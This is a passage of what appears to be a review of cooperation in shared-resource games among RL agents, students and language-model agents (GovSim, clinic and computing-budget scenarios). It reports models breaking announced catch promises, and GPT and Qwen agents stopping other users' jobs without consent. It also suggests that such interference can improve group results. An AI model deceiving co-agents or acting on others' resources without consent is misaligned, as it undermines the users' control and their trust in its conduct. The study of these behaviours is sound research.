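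The same is true of guilt and envy, as Hughes and colleagues partly recognise when they leave open whether inequity aversion could evolve in learning agents. They defend their approach by arguing that many people have such preferences, and that simulations can show what these preferences achieve in a changing world. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't address whether the preferences could evolve. The objection also applies to Dong and colleagues' similarity rule, as it did in their one-round game, because the designer supplies the rule.

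Willis and colleagues avoid part of the objection by treating shared rewards as a contract between selfish agents, and they suggest that fishing nations could use such a contract to exchange part of their profits. But the agents never choose whether to accept the contract. In Commons Harvest, an agent always earned more with the selfish policy, no matter how many others cooperated, so each would prefer to stay out of a contract that bound the others.

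Yang and colleagues have the best reply, because their agents reward others only to increase their own rewards. The designer still provides a way to give rewards and a learning rule that accounts for how others learn, but neither is a form of concern for others. So "altruistic incentives" can emerge from self-interest, if the term means the act of rewarding others. The evidence for this is good in groups of two or three, but Dong and colleagues' results make it doubtful in larger ones.

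Some agents also cooperate without payments or changes to their rewards. In Willis and colleagues' 2025 experiments, groups of two to four did so in Commons Harvest, as did the agents that learned to eat green mushrooms. Even in Clean Up, selfish agents did some cleaning once the apples ran out. In each case, the agent that cooperated got back enough of the benefit to make cooperating worthwhile. When a patch dies, an agent in a group of four bears about a quarter of the loss, but in a group of seven it bears only a seventh. In Geng and colleagues' two-state public goods game, simple learners also cooperate in small groups but not in larger ones.

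The curriculum helped in the mushroom world, but experience alone was not enough in larger groups of harvesters. Willis and colleagues took agents that had learned to harvest alone and put them directly into groups of seven. These agents had already learned how the apples grew but failed to cooperate unless they shared rewards, so a lack of experience with the environment can't be the only reason they failed.

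The orchard's ruin could still be due to the selfish agents' failure to learn how they influence each other. Their networks had a form of memory, so in principle they could have learned to withhold cooperation from agents that overharvested. Patient, selfish players can sometimes sustain cooperation with such threats. But each agent learned as though the others' behaviour were fixed, which makes it hard to discover that its own restraint will lead others to hold back later. The experiments show that seven selfish agents ruin the orchard when they learn in this common way, but they don't show that every selfish strategy would do so.

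## How do people and language models behave when their choices change the game?

The neural-network agents needed millions of steps of experience to learn what restraint could achieve. People can often work this out from a description of the rules, so an experimenter can keep every payoff the same, change only the rule that determines the next state, and see whether people behave differently.

### The same payoffs under three rules

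Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, studied this question with 252 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Pairs of students played one prisoner's dilemma in a low state and a higher-paying one in a high state. In the low state, each student earned 100 cents if both cooperated and 60 cents if both defected. In the high state, the same outcomes paid 180 and 150 cents. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing, and every student played 15 games with randomly chosen partners.

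In one group of students, the state depended on the students' choices. Each pair started in the low state, moved to the high state if both cooperated, and fell back only if both defected there. In a second group, pairs also started in the low state, but chance picked the state of each later round. In a third group, chance picked a state at the start of the game and the pair stayed in it.

Each rule had an easy and a difficult version. In the difficult version, exploiting a cooperator in the high state earned 50 cents more, and the exploited cooperator got 50 cents less. All other payoffs were the same.

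A new calculation from these payoffs shows how much a student loses by defecting under each rule. Suppose both students use GRIM and one defects in the high state. If the state is fixed, she loses 30 cents in each later round, or 90 cents in total after discounting. If chance picks the state, she loses 35 cents per round on average, or 105 in total. If the students' choices determine the state, the pair soon drops to the low state and stays there. Each then earns 60 cents a round instead of 180, so the defector loses about 293 cents in total. The immediate gain from defecting was at most 90 cents in the easy version and more than 105 in the difficult one, so selfish students could sustain cooperation in the difficult high state only if their choices changed the state.

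| What determines the next state | Later loss from defecting in the high state | Cooperation, easy version | Cooperation, difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair's choices | 293 cents | 63% | 61% |
| Chance, every round | 105 cents | 56% | 38% |
| Nothing: the state is fixed | 90 cents | 60% | 35% |

The cooperation rates come from the last five games, when students had some experience. The stronger temptation sharply reduced cooperation under the two rules that left the state out of the students' control, but made almost no difference when their choices determined the state.

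The students seem to have responded to whether cooperation could be sustained despite the temptation to defect, not simply to how much more it earned. When choices determine the state, constant cooperation earns 167% more than constant defection, compared with 33–39% more under the other rules. The gain was just as large in the easy version, yet the three cooperation rates there did not differ significantly. Many students responded immediately. In the first round of their first game, 76% cooperated if their choices determined the state, compared with 38–64% under the other rules.

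These results are good evidence that people take the future state into account, but they don't show whether people do so for their own sake or their partner's. A student who defects also reduces her partner's later earnings, so the rule gives both selfish and caring students more reason to cooperate. In fixed repeated games, Dreber and colleagues could partly separate these motives because they also measured how much people gave away.

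Difficulty cooperating in one state also carried over to the other. When the state was fixed, the low-state game was identical in the easy and difficult versions. Yet towards the end of the sessions, both students cooperated at the start of 55% of low-state games in the easy version and only 32% in the difficult one. The gap was not there at the beginning, but emerged as students gained experience of the high state, where cooperation often failed.

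The same thing happened within games when chance picked the state. Among pairs that cooperated in the first round and were in the low state in the fifth round, 79% were still cooperating in the easy version, but only 43% in the difficult one. Defection in the high state often ended cooperation in both states, even though selfish players could have kept cooperating in the low state and defected only in the high one.

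### Do people respond to the state or to each other?

If the students had responded only to the current state, constant defection would have been the sole equilibrium in all six treatments. This prediction matched 48% of their choices, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The most cooperative equilibrium in which players also react to past defections matched 81%. For example, when choices determined the state, students who had cooperated in the first two rounds nearly always cooperated again if their partner had too. If the partner had defected in the second round, only 17–24% cooperated in the third.

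In an earlier working paper, *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) used a game with a more distinctive state-only equilibrium, where both players cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one. A pair playing this equilibrium moves back and forth between the states and averages 139 cents per round, compared with 175 for a pair that always cooperates. Only about a fifth of the students' choice sequences fitted this equilibrium. According to a statistical estimate, over 60% of the strategies in use would keep a pair cooperating in the high state if both players used them.

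Vespa and Wilson changed the game so that a choice affected the partner only through the next state, as in the shared forest. Students then relied less on the past, and more of them followed the state-only equilibrium. Perhaps people retaliate less against a defection that doesn't immediately lower their payoff. If so, they may fail to use the threats that could protect a forest, even when they can see each other's harvests.

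Having only two states may also have encouraged students to pay attention to each other. Vespa and Wilson note that behaviour in experiments with many possible states has tended to be consistent with state-only strategies. In one such experiment, which Vespa based on Levhari and Mirman's fishery, these strategies could explain the choices of most participants.

Kloosterman (2019), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random element that made beliefs about the future important. With enough experience, participants cooperated more in the treatments where those beliefs favoured cooperation. However, there was stronger evidence that they responded to past actions in ways that don't fit equilibrium play. In particular, they kept cooperating even when the game had developed so that no equilibrium allowed it.

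Students in Vespa and Wilson's 2019 study also cooperated 21–26% of the time in the difficult high state under the two rules where no equilibrium among selfish players allowed it. Concern for the partner could explain this, but so could habit or a hope that the partner would cooperate anyway. The theory for selfish players therefore predicts well how cooperation changes with the rules, but predicts its level less well.

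It is unclear how these findings would apply to a real fishery. The students earned about $19 for a session of 70–90 minutes, and only four rounds of a game counted on average. A captain would have to give up part of a season's income, so she faces a much greater temptation to overfish, but she also has more to lose over decades of fishing. The students also knew exactly what determined the next state, while a captain has to guess how the stock will respond to her catch.

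### Language models in a shared fishery

Researchers can run much longer games with language models, and they usually start with GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the standard fishery, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents choose their catches at the same time, and they can talk between harvests. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to 100 units.

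If each agent takes 10 units from a full lake, the 50 that remain grow back to 100. If each takes 12 instead, the lake recovers only to 80 and then to 40, which is too little for a third harvest of 60. Slight overharvesting therefore causes a rapid collapse. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource, and most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of harvesting.

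Newer models still fail often. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Most were small, and none was among the strongest models available by late 2026. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and starved if it ran short and had no savings left. In some runs, the agents could also write laws, such as catch limits, as short computer programs and vote on them.

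| Lake's capacity | At least one agent left after 12 rounds: no laws | With laws | All 12 rounds and nobody starved: no laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 100 | 72.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| falls to 65 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| falls to 56 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 2.5% |

A lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 units per round, well above the 35 that five agents need. Even so, nearly half of the groups that could talk but had no laws lost the lake or let somebody starve. Laws seemed to help in this lake, but each percentage comes from only 40 runs, and the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When capacity fell to 65, the agents could all have survived by saving fish from the early rounds, but they rarely did.

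When capacity fell to 56, the lake could no longer feed five agents. They often proposed removing a member but rarely approved it. Rehm tested how much this depended on presentation by asking agents to vote on variants of the same law. The law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. In another test, agents' support for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one sentence in the prompt.

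Models' behavior also depends on how the game is described. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with a Qwen3.5 model and no communication. They presented the shared resource as a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem, and varied how the prompt told agents to reason. The table shows how much of the 12 rounds the resource survived, averaged over 50 games.

| What agents had to do | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
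|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 47% | 21% | 12% |
| Predict the others' actions and respond to them | 63% | 20% | 14% |
| Work out from the situation how to divide the resource | 99% | 72% | 85% |

Language models are trained on many discussions of famous dilemmas, so their restraint in a simulated fishery may partly reflect textbook advice. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Hardin's own example was a shared pasture, yet under the simplest instructions the resource survived less than half as long there as in the fishery.

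Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting the others' actions often failed because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The most successful instructions had each agent recognise that what it took was lost to the others, then work out shares for the whole team. These instructions come close to giving the agents the answer. They also encourage the agents to think as a team, so the improvement could come from a better understanding of the game, a change in goals, or both.

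The same ambiguity affects measuring a model's altruism in this way. A student can spend the money she earns, but a language model pursues a simulated catch only as far as its training and prompt lead it to. Adding a sentence about duty to the community to the prompt may have the same effect as raising α. These simulations therefore show how a particular model behaves under particular instructions, and results from one set of prompts don't establish that it has a stable level of concern for others.

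Communication doesn't reliably solve the problem, because agents can break their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives examples from a lake that collapses if three agents catch more than nine fish in total. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing and then took five fish, reasoning that the others had caught none. In another, it announced that it would catch two but took none, reasoning that the lake might collapse. Counting broken promises is a poor way to measure selfishness, because only the first of these served the model's own interest.

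### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could join an institution that allowed sanctions. Traditional language models almost never free-rode, while reasoning models did this much more often, were less likely to join the institution, and earned less in total.

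More recent reasoning models appear to cooperate selectively. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with partners who played a generous strategy, but only 18% of the time with those who played an extortionate one. They responded more strongly to the partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperation was best for everyone, only the reasoning models always cooperated.

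Neither of these studies involved a changing resource, where more reasoning could help an agent foresee the damage from overuse. In Rehm's scarcest fishery, letting agents reason at length raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all eleven successful groups expelled at least one member. Giving agents shared savings produced the same success rate, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with savings.

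Together, these results suggest that reasoning makes models respond more closely to the incentives they face. This reduces cooperation where free riding benefits the individual, and may increase it where agents would otherwise misjudge the future.

### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

In GovSim, each agent harvests for itself. People who use AI agents at work create a related problem when each agent acts for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams that had one agent per user with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and 77 scenarios in four settings:

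- researchers sharing an overnight budget for computing jobs
- programmers trying to get their code tested and merged before a deadline
- patients needing urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic
- people arranging a group meal or trip.

Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result in the computing task, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In the programming task, the figures were 81% and 92%. In the group bookings, the coordinator also honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

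The computing task most resembles a commons. In one scenario, four researchers wanted jobs that would use 288 million tokens (the units providers use to measure a model's text), but their budget was 100 million. Many agents did nothing, rather than rushing to use the budget for their own users. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Teams that did poorly also tended to use more tokens on jobs they never finished.

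Agents can also underuse a shared resource because they think alike, which does not require them to be selfish or altruistic. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could handle a limited number of requests. When all nine saw the same record of past successes, they left capacity unused. In two of the models, giving each agent a different random number instead of the same one greatly changed the results, although the agents still chose each service about as often overall.

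In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Group results were usually better in runs with this interference than in runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed part of the budget for more valuable work. An agent that never interferes without consent may therefore leave the group worse off.

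The coordinator differs from a team in that it serves everybody and has everyone's requests in one place. Paliskara and colleagues give several reasons to think that having the requests in one place explains much of the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that an agent should care about the whole group instead of one user.

In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 57% of the time when information about a patient arrived over several calls, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When each patient gave all the information in one call, the teams succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%. For group bookings, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. When a software check forced Claude Opus 5 agents to read their messages first, 73% of previously failed bookings succeeded, compared with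 46% when they were run again without the check.

Claude Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without direct messages, succeeding 81% of the time instead of 70%, because they could still share information through patients' notes. But in the computing task, teams that couldn't communicate achieved only 7% of the best possible result.

Clear instructions could help separate agents do better than the coordinator, even though each agent still had its own user. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. In the programming task, telling the Opus 5 agents the order in which the release manager wanted the work was enough.

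A group may also need only one agent responsible for the total. Paliskara and colleagues gave the computing teams a leader that had no user of its own and was told to get the most value from the budget. Teams with a leader did better at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. With four or eight users, teams whose leader was also told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator.

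Concern for others may still matter. If a user's job comes last on the leader's list, that user's agent serves them worse by stepping aside. Advice alone improved the results, so some agents were presumably willing to step aside, but a strictly loyal agent might have refused. The comparison between teams and coordinators can't measure how much of this willingness a group needs. Researchers could test this by giving every agent the full list of requests and varying only whose interests it has to serve.
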